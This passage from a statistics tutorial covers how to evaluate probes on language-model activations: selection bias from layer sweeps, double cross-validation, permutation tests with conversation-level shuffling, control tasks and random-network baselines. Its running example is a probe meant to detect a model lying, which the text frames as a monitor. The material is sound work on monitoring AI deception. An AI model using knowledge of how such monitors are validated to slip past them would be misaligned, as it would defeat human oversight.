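Using all the variables is often safer than selecting some. *The Probability of Chance Correlation Using Partial Least Squares (PLS)* reports experiments with random numbers in which PLS produced chance correlations much less often than stepwise regression, which selects variables one at a time. PLS produced them even less often as the variables increasingly outnumbered the samples. These were presumably correlations that survived cross-validation, because PLS can fit random training data almost perfectly.

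### The same choices in a network

The most common selection in probing is the layer sweep, in which researchers train a probe at every layer and report the best. It resembles interval PLS, since all 4,096 activations at a layer are kept or dropped together, and adjacent layers tend to hold similar information, as adjacent intervals do. Neurons within a layer don't form comparable intervals, because their order is arbitrary.

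Researchers often use a filter to find which neurons matter. They compute the difference between each neuron's average activations in the two classes, rank the neurons by the size of that difference, and keep the top 16 or so. They can also train a probe on all the neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, retrain, and repeat until few are left. This is called backward elimination. A sparse probe is an embedded method because it selects neurons during fitting. It replaces the usual penalty on squared weights with $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The larger $\lambda$ is, the fewer neurons remain.

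Uninformative variable elimination would also work for the lie probe if the team left out whole conversations rather than single sentences. The team would add 4,096 noise columns and refit the probe 48 times, leaving out one training conversation each time. If it left out single sentences, neurons that merely follow a conversation's topic would look more stable than the noise, because 19 similar sentences would remain in the data.

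All these methods use the labels, and so does choosing the penalty strength or keeping the best of several random seeds. Any of these steps can therefore select something that fits these particular labels by luck.

### How far the best score exceeds the truth

Suppose there are $m$ options, and option $k$ has a true accuracy of $\mu_k$. On a finite test set its score is $\mu_k+s z_k$, where $s$ is the standard error and $z_k$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The team picks the option with the highest score, $k^*$. This score exceeds the option's true accuracy by $s z_{k^*}$. Since $z_{k^*}$ cannot be larger than the largest of all the $z_k$,

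$$\text{expected excess}\;\le\; s\cdot E\bigl[\max(z_1,\dots,z_m)\bigr].$$

If all the options are equally good, the luckiest one always wins, so the two sides are equal. If one option is far better than the rest, it wins regardless of luck, and the excess is close to zero.

For independent scores, the expected maximum is 0.56 with two options, 2.16 with 40 and 2.75 with 200. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, approximate it by

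$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{m-\alpha}{m-2\alpha+1}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the normal curve. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 to be cautious, which gives 2.81 for 200 options.

Suppose the lie probe's labels came from coin tosses, so every probe has a true accuracy of 50%. With 240 independent test sentences, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/240}$, or 3.2 percentage points, and the best of 200 probes would score about 59% on average. But the 240 sentences come from only 12 conversations and carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, which raises the standard error to 8.3 points and the expected best score to about 73%. Most readers would take 73% on held-out conversations as decent evidence that a probe works.

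In practice the bias would be smaller, because probes at neighbouring layers tend to get the same sentences wrong. Suppose the scores of any two options have correlation $r$. Each $z_k$ is then the sum of a part shared by all the options, which doesn't affect the choice, and a separate part scaled by $\sqrt{1-r}$. The excess is scaled by the same factor, so with $r=0.75$ it halves, and the expected best scores fall to about 54% and 61%.

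The team probably won't know $r$, but it can roughly estimate the bias from the scores. McLatchie and Vehtari estimate the spread from the scores in the upper half of the candidates, then multiply it by the expected maximum. If the best candidate's lead over a baseline model is smaller than this product, they treat the candidates as practically equivalent. Luck that all the candidates share does not widen the spread, so the estimate partly allows for correlation. However, real differences between layers do widen it and can make the estimated bias too large. The method also assumes that the scores have no extreme outliers. They provide a check for this, which needs at least ten candidates, and recommend slower methods when it fails.

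McLatchie and Vehtari tested the method on simulated data with 100 observations, comparing models with one predictor each, where at most one predictor was related to the outcome. With two candidates, the bias was negligible. With 100, the best score was unreliable until the real predictor's correlation with the outcome reached about 0.3. They scored models by the probability they assigned to unseen data, so these results do not translate directly into percentage points of accuracy.

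A model chosen using a biased score can still be a good choice. In the same simulation, the selected model predicted new data about as well as the best available model, even when its score was much too high. If 40 layers are equally good, it hardly matters which one the team picks. But Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, found that maximising a cross-validation score tends to select overfitted models when data are scarce, because the score varies so much. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that low variance in a selection score is at least as important as lack of bias. Adding five points to every layer's score leaves the ranking unchanged, but noise can change it.

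Repeated selection makes the problem worse. In forward selection, each step adds the remaining variable with the best score, which may be best partly by chance, and keeps it for all later steps. The cross-validation score can then peak at an intermediate number of variables, making a smaller model look better than the full one. McLatchie and Vehtari consider such a peak a warning sign of selection bias. A sparse probe with 30 neurons that seems to beat the full probe is suspect for the same reason, although leaving out noisy neurons can also improve performance.

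### Selection on data without a signal

The urine spectra of the 23 volunteers, 11 men and 12 women, show how a choice as small as the number of PLS components can affect the score. The chemists shuffled the sex labels 2,000 times and tried to predict the shuffled labels from the spectra. An unbiased procedure should misclassify 11.5 people on average.

| How the errors were counted | Average errors out of 23 |
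|---|---|
| On the same people used to fit the model | 1.5 |
| By cross-validation, using the same scores to choose the number of components | 10.0 |
| By double cross-validation, with separate people for choosing and scoring | 11.5 |

Ordinary cross-validation removed most of the optimism but left a bias of 1.5 errors. This is about 0.6 standard errors, since guessing on 23 people gives a standard error of 2.4. By the formula above, choosing between two independent models would produce about the same bias. Trying many numbers of components adds little more bias because the resulting models make similar predictions. With the true labels, double cross-validation gave 3.35 errors on average, so the real difference between men and women was still detectable under the stricter procedure.

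The bias is much larger when the choice is among thousands of variables. Suppose a chemist has 40 samples of pure noise, each with 2,000 variables, and keeps the few dozen variables that correlate best with the labels across all 40 samples before cross-validating a model. The model will make almost no errors in cross-validation but do no better than guessing on new samples.

Cross-validation fails here because it is run after the variables have been selected using all the samples. With 40 samples, a noise variable typically has a correlation of about 0.16 with the labels, positive or negative, but the strongest of 2,000 will reach around 0.5. That correlation exists across all 40 samples, including the ones cross-validation later leaves out. A few dozen such variables together can easily predict every label.

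### Selecting genes before splitting the data

Several cancer research groups made this mistake around 2000, when they reported that they could classify tumours almost without error from the activity of two or three genes. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two of the data sets: 62 colon tissue samples with 2,000 genes, and 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes. When they selected genes on all the samples and cross-validated afterwards, three genes gave an error rate of 6.5% for colon tissue and zero for leukaemia. The error rates rose to about 15% and 5% when they repeated the selection inside every fold.

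One of the earlier groups had selected its genes using all the samples before splitting them at random into a training set and a test set. It repeated the split 200 times and averaged the test errors. Even though the test sets were separate, every test sample had already influenced the choice of genes. With three genes, the group reported an average test error of 10.7% for colon tissue and again zero for leukaemia.

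To find out which estimate was right, Ambroise and McLachlan split the colon samples in half 50 times and used only one half to select genes and train the classifier. The error on the other half stayed above 15% however many genes they kept. Cross-validation with the selection inside each fold gave a similar error. They used a linear support vector machine, a classifier closely related to a probe, and eliminated the genes with the smallest weights, as a researcher might eliminate neurons. Selection hardly improved the predictions, but it let them discard most of the genes without making the predictions worse.

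The tumour data contained a real effect, which the biased scores exaggerated. A classifier that is right 85% of the time may still be useful. Biased scores in probing probably also usually exaggerate real effects, which makes the mistake harder to notice than if the result were impossible.

Camacho describes selecting variables using the full data set as a bad practice that is still widespread. He considers it an equivalent error to run a t-test on the selected variables with the same data, because the test doesn't account for the variables that were rejected.

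### Double cross-validation

With plenty of data, the remedy is to divide it into three parts, for training, choosing and scoring. If that would make the parts too small, double cross-validation, also known as nested cross-validation, lets every sample serve all three purposes, but never two in the same round. McLatchie and Vehtari trace the method to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who described it in 1974 as the "double cross".

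For the lie probe, with all 60 conversations, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the conversations into six outer folds of ten.
2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the other 50 conversations into five inner folds of ten.
3. For every combination of layer, position and penalty strength, train a probe on four inner folds and score it on the fifth. Do this five times, so that each inner fold is left out once. Any scaling or selection of neurons is part of the training and starts afresh each time.
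4. Choose the combination with the best average score and retrain that probe on all 50 conversations.
5. Score it once on the outer fold from step 2.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other five outer folds and average the six scores.

A single random division into folds may give an estimate that is too high or too low by chance. In *repeated* double cross-validation, which Filzmoser and two colleagues proposed for PLS in 2009, the chemist runs the whole procedure many times with different random folds and averages the estimates. The variation between runs shows how much the result depends on the division.

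With ten penalty strengths, the lie probe has 2,000 combinations. Steps 2 to 4 therefore require 10,000 fits for each outer fold, or 60,000 in all, plus six to retrain the selected combinations. At a tenth of a second per fit, this takes about an hour and 40 minutes. The team needs to run the language model only once on each sentence, because the activations do not depend on the probe. Storing the activations for all 200 layer-position pairs takes about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. For most probes, computing time and storage are therefore poor reasons to skip the procedure.

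Computing time can be a good reason to avoid a nested search when the selection involves a long search. McLatchie and Vehtari report that a single forward search could take several hours in their experiments, which makes a nested version impractical, whereas their correction takes seconds or minutes. When a full nested search would take too long, they suggest running it only up to the model size at which the ordinary score peaks.

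Double cross-validation also makes better use of scarce conversations. The outer loop tests all 60, which together give about as much information as 179 independent sentences, compared with 36 for the 12 held-out conversations. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error falls from 6.7 to roughly 3 percentage points. The real gain may be somewhat smaller because the six training sets overlap.

A good model can still score well under a strict procedure, provided the labels are informative. *Assessing the statistical validity of proteomics based biomarkers* (2007) applied double cross-validation to blood serum from healthy people and from patients with Gaucher disease, an inherited disorder. The model recognised 89% of the patients and 90% of the healthy controls. Tests with shuffled labels also supported the use of double cross-validation for any procedure with a parameter to tune.

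The protection disappears if the selection takes place outside the outer loop. Kepplinger and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the subset of variables with the best repeated double cross-validation score. They ran it on 125 of the compounds and kept 84 completely apart. The selected model's typical prediction error was 3.3 units on the retention scale for the 125 compounds and 8.3 for the other 84. Each subset of variables had been evaluated carefully, but the winning score was optimistic because the algorithm had picked the best of about a million such evaluations. A simpler and faster score, which replaced the outer loop with one random split per repetition, gave errors of 4.2 and 7.3. It was also optimistic, but it led to a better model.

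Mistakes within the inner loop do less harm to the final score. Camacho points out that training and validation data do not strictly need to be independent of each other, as long as the test data are independent of both. If the team split the inner folds by sentence, it might choose a layer where a probe can easily recognise conversations, and end up with a worse probe than necessary. The outer folds would still give an unbiased score for that probe.

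### Which model to keep

Double cross-validation leaves the team with six probes, perhaps from six different layers. The team should not choose among them by outer score, because that would use the test data for selection.

One option is to run steps 3 and 4 once more on all 60 conversations and use the resulting probe. No data remain to test this probe, so the outer score describes the procedure that produced it. That score probably slightly underestimates the probe's performance, because the probe is trained on 60 conversations instead of 50.

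The team could also keep all six probes and average their predictions. The average may vary less than a single probe's prediction, and disagreement among the probes signals uncertainty. The chemists who studied the urine spectra preferred this approach. They built 1,000 models from different divisions of the data and predicted each volunteer only with models that had not used that person's sample. The models were right every time for seven of the 23 volunteers, wrong almost every time for one woman, and split about evenly on some of the others.

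A single probe is more convenient for a monitor that has to run on every sentence. If the six probes read the same layer and position, the team can average their weights and intercepts into one probe, because an average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. If they read different layers, the monitor has to record activations at each one. The score may still be right if the layers differ, but the team then has no good evidence that any one layer is where the model represents lying.

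### Choosing between kinds of probe

Researchers can also bias a comparison between methods by giving one method more chances to score well than another. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) designed their study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, to avoid this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a vector of activations as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are non-zero for any text. Each latent is supposed to correspond to a recognisable concept, so a probe on a few latents might need less data than a probe on the raw activations.

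Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For the sparse autoencoder probes, they ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, using only training data, and fitted a sparse logistic regression to the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five methods that use the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and reported its AUROC on test data. They did this once with only the five raw-activation methods and once with the sparse autoencoder probes added. They call this procedure the "quiver of arrows" because it measures how much a new method adds to the ones a researcher already has.

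With ample, balanced data, sparse autoencoder probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding more methods to choose from can lower the test score, because a new method that does best on the validation data by luck replaces one that would have done better on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several sparse autoencoder probes at once gave those probes more chances to be chosen by luck. They therefore also compared the best sparse autoencoder probe with the best ordinary probe directly on the test data, and the ordinary probe still scored higher on average.

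In the same study, the measured advantage of sparse autoencoder probes depended heavily on which options the ordinary probes were given. Sparse autoencoder probes that read only the last token's latents beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave these probes each latent's maximum over all tokens in the text, but left the ordinary probes with the last token, the figure rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 tasks. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens and the version of each type of probe was chosen on validation data. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from giving the sparse autoencoder probes an option that the ordinary probes lacked.

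Validation scores don't always settle the choice between methods. Some training sets in the study had only a handful of examples, and most methods then had perfect validation scores, so the choice depended on a tie-breaking rule that favoured sparse autoencoders. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels, the corruption also affected the validation labels, so they compared two fixed methods instead of choosing by validation score.

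Kantamneni and colleagues disclose a small leak in their own study. They used test scores to decide which sparse autoencoders to study and how many latents to keep. They averaged these scores over more than 100 tasks, with a mean of 1,945 test examples per task, so the standard error is only around 0.1 percentage points. Any resulting bias must be tiny, and it would favour the sparse autoencoders, which still performed worse.

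### How much data makes the bias negligible

Chemists worry about selection partly because their datasets can be as small as 23 urine samples, while a language model can process 100,000 texts overnight. The table shows how far the best score is expected to exceed chance, in percentage points of accuracy, when every option has chance-level true accuracy and the scores are independent.

| Independent test examples | Best of 2 | Best of 40 | Best of 200 | Best of 163,840 |
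|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 36 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 22.9 | 37 |
| 240 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 14 |
| 1,945 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The last column covers a search through every neuron in the 40-layer model. If the options have a true accuracy of 90% instead of 50%, all the figures are 0.6 times as large, and correlation between the options reduces them further.

Sweeping over 200 layers and positions adds at most about one point to the score with 20,000 independent test examples, but may add three with around 2,000. A three-point bias matters little for a probe that scores 95% when chance is 50%, but it could account for a one-point advantage of layer 17 over layer 18. With a few hundred examples, the sweep alone can produce a score that looks like a modest finding. The bias depends much more on the amount of data than on the number of options. Going from 40 options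 to 163,840 roughly doubles it, while going from 240 examples to 20,000 cuts it by a factor of nine.

The first column of the table counts *independent* examples, though, and many large text collections contain far fewer of these than their size suggests. If the lie-probe team collected 20,000 test sentences from conversations of 20 sentences each, with the same correlation as before, those sentences would be equivalent to about 3,000 independent ones. The team would need about 6,700 such conversations to match the last row.

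The problem is also easy to avoid with plenty of data. A team with 20,000 independent examples can choose the layer on 5,000 of them, report the score on the other 15,000, and lose almost no precision. It could even choose the layer without its own data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes did best at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, about halfway through each model. A team that uses this result to fix layer 20 of its 40-layer model in advance may miss a slightly better layer, but its choice of layer adds no selection bias to the score.

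The lie-probe team has only 60 conversations, too few to set many aside for choosing a layer. It should either fix the layer and position beforehand or use double cross-validation. If the team has already looked at the test scores of all 200 probes, the 12 held-out conversations can no longer give an unbiased score for the best one, and the team needs to collect new conversations.

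## Testing a probe against chance

Double cross-validation gives the lie-probe team an unbiased score, but that score can still be high by luck. Suppose the procedure scores 57% on the 60 conversations. The conversations carry about as much information as 179 independent sentences, so random guessing would score at least 57% about 3% of the time. The 3% figure depends on a rough estimate of how much the sentences in a conversation resemble each other. A permutation test avoids this estimate by running the same procedure on the same activations with meaningless labels and recording the scores.

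### The permutation test

Suppose 30 of the 60 conversations took place under the instruction to lie. The test then has five steps:

1. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the conversations. There are still 30 of each kind, but they no longer have anything to do with the instruction.
3. Run the whole analysis again, including the choice of layer, position and penalty strength, and record the score.
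4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ shuffled scores, and count how many are at least as high as the real one. Call this number $b$.
5. Compute
$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

If 12 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, $p$ is 13/1000, or 0.013.

The null hypothesis is that the labels are independent of the activations. If it is true, the real arrangement of labels is no more likely than any other arrangement of 30 and 30, and the real score is one more draw from the distribution of shuffled scores. The real score is then equally likely to hold any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so the probability of getting $p\le 0.05$ is at most 5% for any number of shuffles.

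The added 1 stands for the real labelling. Without it, $p$ would be zero whenever no shuffle matched the real score, which happens once in $B+1$ tests under the null hypothesis. With 19 shuffles, that is 5% of tests. Using more shuffles lowers the smallest possible $p$ and makes the estimate more precise. If the exact value is 0.05, an estimate from 100 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.02, and one from 2,000 shuffles about 0.005.

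A team with a finished probe and 12 conversations it hasn't used can run a quicker test by keeping the probe as it is and shuffling only the test labels. With six conversations of each kind there are 924 arrangements, so the team can try them all, and the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.001. With three of each kind there are only 20 arrangements, and $p$ can't fall below 0.05. This version tests one particular probe, whereas the five steps above test the procedure that produces probes.

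### What chance looks like

Shuffling the sex labels 2,000 times in the urine study was such a test. The real labels gave 3.35 errors out of 23, and none of the shuffles did as well, so $p$ was below 0.0005. The AUROC was 0.80 with the real labels and averaged 0.5 with shuffled ones.

The result for $Q^2$ is more surprising. The real labels gave a $Q^2$ of 0.5. Always guessing the mean scores about 0, so a reader might expect the shuffled scores to lie around 0 too, but they lay around −0.5. If predictions $\hat y$ are unrelated to the labels $y$ and have the same mean, then

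$$Q^2 \approx 1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

A useless model that makes varied predictions therefore does worse than one that always predicts the mean. Even so, 6% of the shuffles had a $Q^2$ above 0, so a slightly positive $Q^2$ would not have been significant at the 5% level on these data. The chemists could learn this from the shuffles, which have the same sample size, outliers and correlations as the real analysis, but not from a general table of good $Q^2$ values.

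A permutation test can't make up for a poor sample, though. In another study, chemists measured 947 substances in blood plasma from 50 lean and 50 obese people. They drew ten random subsets of five lean and five obese people and fitted PLS-DA to each. The cross-validated error ranged from 0% to 60%. The models from the best and worst subsets each misclassified half of the remaining people. The chemists concluded that neither cross-validation nor a permutation test can reveal that a sample is too small or unrepresentative. They also found that a model could do well in the permutation test despite a high cross-validated error.

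### Repeating every step that uses the labels

In that study, the chemists chose the number of PLS components with the real labels and then used the same number for every shuffle. This gives the real labels a small advantage, because they tuned the model to those labels. The advantage is much larger when the labels also determine which variables enter the model.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki measured how the method of choosing a model's input columns affects the false positive rate of a permutation test. They used ratings of how pleasant English words are and a vector of 300 numbers for each word, and shuffled the ratings to remove any relation between the two. Their model kept the 10% of columns that correlated most with the ratings. When they chose these columns once, using all the data, and then ran a permutation test on the reduced table, the result was significant in 99.6% of runs in one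 setting and 92% in the other. When they repeated the choice for every shuffle, using only the training data, the rate was about 5%, as it should be.

The faulty version fails because someone used the original labels to pick the columns in the reduced table. Those columns all correlate with the original labels by luck and have no such correlation with any reshuffled set, so the test finds a difference that the selection created. Steps that ignore the labels, such as computing activations or averaging them over tokens, give the same result for every shuffle, so the team needs to run them only once.

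For the lie probe, the most important step to repeat for each shuffle is the choice among 200 layers and positions. Suppose the best of the 200 probes scores 73% on the 12 held-out conversations. If the team compares this with the scores a single probe gets on shuffled labels, $p$ is about 0.003. The correct comparison is with the best of the 200 scores from each shuffle. If the 200 probes made independent errors, the best score would reach 73% in about 45% of the shuffles. Using the best score from each shuffle handles selection bias without a formula. It also accounts for the correlation between neighbouring layers, because the shuffled analyses use the same layers.

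Chemists have built variable selection into permutation tests for PLS-DA in the same way. However, the stricter test can miss real effects. In a hypothetical example, five of 540 variables each have a correlation of 0.4 with the labels, and the rest have none. With 40 samples, about six of the 535 uncorrelated variables will reach 0.4 by chance, so a model built on the strongest variables will hardly do better than one built on shuffled labels. With 160 samples, an uncorrelated variable will almost never reach 0.4, so the five informative ones are easy to identify.

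Chemists who predict a compound's properties from its structure call this kind of test y-randomization, because it shuffles the outcome $y$. They describe each compound by a large pool of numbers, called descriptors, and select a few for a regression. In 2007, Rücker and colleagues measured how well such a regression can fit by chance in two ways, first by shuffling the outcomes and selecting again from the real descriptors, and then by replacing the descriptors with random numbers. For the same number of compounds and descriptors, the random numbers gave a higher chance $R^2$. Real descriptors correlate with each other, so a pool of them offers fewer independent choices than a pool of random numbers.

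Rücker and colleagues recommend both comparisons where possible. The random-number version is harder to beat, but outsiders can run it even when the original descriptors are unpublished. They applied it to several published regressions, and some failed. For probes, the comparison has to use held-out scores.

### Shuffling conversations, not sentences

All 20 sentences of a conversation share a label, so they must still share one after shuffling. If the team shuffles the 1,200 sentence labels individually, each conversation becomes a random mixture of lying and honest sentences, which the team could never have collected.

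This makes the shuffled scores vary too little. With real labels, a probe tends to be right or wrong on many sentences of a conversation together, which is why the design effect is 6.7. With individually shuffled labels, it is right or wrong on each sentence independently. The shuffled scores then vary as if there were 1,200 independent sentences, and their standard deviation is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{6.7}$, or about 2.6. A test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 26% of the time.

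Suppose a probe scores 60% on the 240 held-out sentences. Shuffling the sentence labels gives $p\approx 0.001$, while shuffling the labels of the 12 conversations gives $p\approx 0.12$. Researchers would probably report the first result as strong evidence, but the data are very weak evidence that the probe beats chance.

The shuffle should also match how the team assigned the labels. If the team wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one twice, once with the instruction and once without, a random shuffle could give both versions the same label, which the design rules out. The team should instead toss a coin for each scenario and swap its two labels on heads, which gives $2^{30}$, or about a billion, possible arrangements. If conversations collected over several weeks resemble their neighbours in time, the shuffled labels must also keep their time order.

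### A faster test for ridge probes

One run of double cross-validation for the lie probe takes an hour and 40 minutes, so 999 shuffles would take 69 days on one processor. The team could make do with 99 shuffles on ten processors, which would take about 17 hours. It could also replace logistic regression with ridge regression, which fits labels of +1 and −1 by least squares with a penalty on squared weights. If $X$ holds the training activations and $Z$ the held-out ones, its held-out predictions are

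$$\hat y = Z(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y = Hy.$$

The matrix $H$ does not depend on the labels, so the team can compute it once for each training set, layer, position and penalty strength. Each shuffle then takes one multiplication. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, chose ridge regression over logistic regression for this reason. The team can still choose the best layer anew for each shuffle, since it has the predictions for every layer. But if the team uses the labels to select individual neurons, $H$ changes with every shuffle and the team must recompute it.

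Lenartowicz and Plisiecki use the same shortcut in a test that they developed for PLS and then applied to a ridge probe:

1. Draw $J$ random divisions of the data into two halves (they use 50) and keep them for the whole test.
2. In each division, fit the model on one half, predict the other half, and compute the correlation $r_j$ between predictions and outcomes.
3. Convert each correlation to $z_j=\operatorname{arctanh}(r_j)$, which makes its distribution closer to normal, and take the average, $\bar z$.
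4. Shuffle the outcomes, recompute $\bar z$ with the same shuffled outcomes in all $J$ divisions, and repeat this $B$ times. The $p$-value is again $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

This test is exact, so its false-alarm rate does not exceed the nominal level at any sample size. It requires the rows of data to be independent draws from the same distribution. In simulations with a ridge probe, the false-alarm rate at the 5% level was between 4.6% and 5.5%. The test also detected real relations more often than an older permutation test based on $Q^2$. With noise added to the ratings of 40 words, it detected the relation 43% of the time, compared with 28% for the older test. With 200 words, the detection rates were 100% and 70%.

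There is also an approximate version that needs no shuffles. It compares

$$t=\frac{\bar z}{S\sqrt{\frac1J+\frac{n_2}{n_1}}}$$

with a $t$ distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom. Here $S$ is the standard deviation of the $z_j$, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the training and test halves. An ordinary $t$-test would have only $1/J$ under the root, as if the 50 divisions were 50 separate experiments. But they all reuse the same data, and the ordinary test raised false alarms 27–40% of the time. With equal halves, the extra term makes the standard error about seven times as large.

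The approximation is safe for one-component PLS at the 5% and 10% levels if there are at least 25 samples and the data have a stable rank of at least 3. The stable rank is 1 divided by the first principal component's share of the variance, after scaling every column to the same variance. If a single direction dominates, PLS finds nearly the same direction in every division. The result then depends on how that direction happens to correlate with the outcome, and 50 divisions add little. Near-infrared spectra usually have a stable rank below 3 because their wavelengths are highly collinear. A set of gasoline spectra had a stable rank of about 1.4, and in a set of meat spectra the first component held 98.6% of the variance.

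For a ridge probe, the approximation was too strict even on data that met both conditions. With 200 words, its false-alarm rate was 1.6% instead of 5%, which reduces its ability to detect real relations. A team with a ridge probe should use the exact version.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki tested the ridge probe on word vectors and spectra, not on the activations of a deep network. The argument that the test is exact also applies to activations, but it requires independent rows, and the 1,200 sentences are not independent because they come from only 60 conversations. The lie-probe team could average the activations over each conversation and run the test on 60 rows. This would lose little, since all sentences in a conversation have the same label.

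Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the activations predict the labels better than chance. The same researchers stress that a probe can pass this test while relying on something other than the intended concept. A tiny $p$-value also doesn't mean that an effect is large. On the ratings of 13,365 words, adding a third PLS component raised the cross-validated $R^2$ only from 0.601 to 0.619, and a fourth raised it to 0.625, yet their $p$-values were about $10^{-24}$ and $10^{-11}$. Researchers who can generate 100,000 texts will find that almost any relation is significant, so they should focus more on its size.

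### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their main example was a probe for parts of speech. They gave every word type a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as an adverb in both the training and the test sentences. Because the tags are random, the probe can predict them in the test sentences only by recognising words it saw in training.

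They trained the probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the random tags its selectivity. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe can memorise nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher there, at 31.4 points.

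A control task resembles a permutation test that shuffles labels by group, except that it deliberately puts the same words on both sides of the split, so memorising them helps as much as possible. The permutation test keeps each group on one side, so memorising the training groups doesn't help and shuffled scores stay near chance. The 71.2% is therefore not a chance level, and comparing it with 97.2% gives no $p$-value. High accuracy on random tags shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task, where learning a general rule may be easier.

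The lie-probe team could build its own control task by labelling each conversation by coin toss and splitting the sentences at random into training and test sets. A score of 90% would show that a probe can recognise conversations well enough to make a random split worthless. With whole conversations held out, the same labels should give about 50%. Braun uses "control task" for something closer to this second check, with random labels unrelated to the text's content. A good score on that check reveals a leak in the analysis, usually in the scaling or the folds.

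### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with the language model BERT. The researchers gave the network random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over the tokens. Some principal components of these activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at $p<0.05$. The correlations were weak, and the researchers do not expect them to remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. But a probe could predict the sentiment to some extent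 in cross-validation.

Even a random network assigns each word its own vector, and the average of these vectors contains information about which words occur in the sentence. A probe can use this information to learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. With enough sentences, a permutation test should correctly reject its null hypothesis, because the labels and the activations both depend on the words, but this isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

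To test for learning, the researchers replace the shuffled labels with random networks. They train the same kind of probe on $B$ copies of the network with new random weights, count how many copies score at least as high as the trained network, and compute $p$ by the same formula. The texts and labels stay the same throughout. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.0099. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such experiments, all with tenfold cross-validation:

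- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. The gap did tend to grow in the later layers, so the result is weak evidence that BERT had learned nothing about sentiment.
- **Parts of speech.** With 500 sentences, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The other layers may well contain the same information, since much of it is already available from the identity of each word.
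- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. Here the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained network's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the random scores.

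What the test can show depends on which weights are randomised. If the researchers had also randomised the word vectors in the geography experiment, a rejection could have come entirely from what those vectors contain. Because they kept the vectors, they could show that the later layers add something. The number-comparison probe of He and colleagues, which also worked on an untrained network, raised the same concern.

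The paper also suggests applying a random rotation to the activations, which mixes the neurons but preserves all distances and angles. This would be pointless for a ridge probe, or any other linear probe with a penalty on squared weights, unless the team rescales each neuron separately. If a rotation $R$ turns $h$ into $Rh$, the weights $Rw$ give the same predictions as before, because $(Rw)^\top(Rh)=w^\top h$. They also have the same penalty, because rotation doesn't change their length. Every rotated score would equal the real one, and $p$ would always be 1. A rotation is useful for testing whether a sparse probe's particular neurons matter.

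If the lie-probe team claims that the model has learned to represent lying, it should test the probe against a random network. If the team only wants a monitor that raises correct alarms, it doesn't need this test, though if an untrained network would serve as well, a classifier applied directly to the text might do the job with less compute.

### A correction noisier than its null

A team may want to subtract something from a probe's score before testing it, such as a simpler model's score. Braun found that this can go wrong in two ways. Braun wanted to detect whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training, and used a probe that tries to separate them from reference questions that were not in the training data. The probe will also detect any difference in wording between the two sets. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both training exposure and wording,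 so a small $p$ would not show which one the probe had found.

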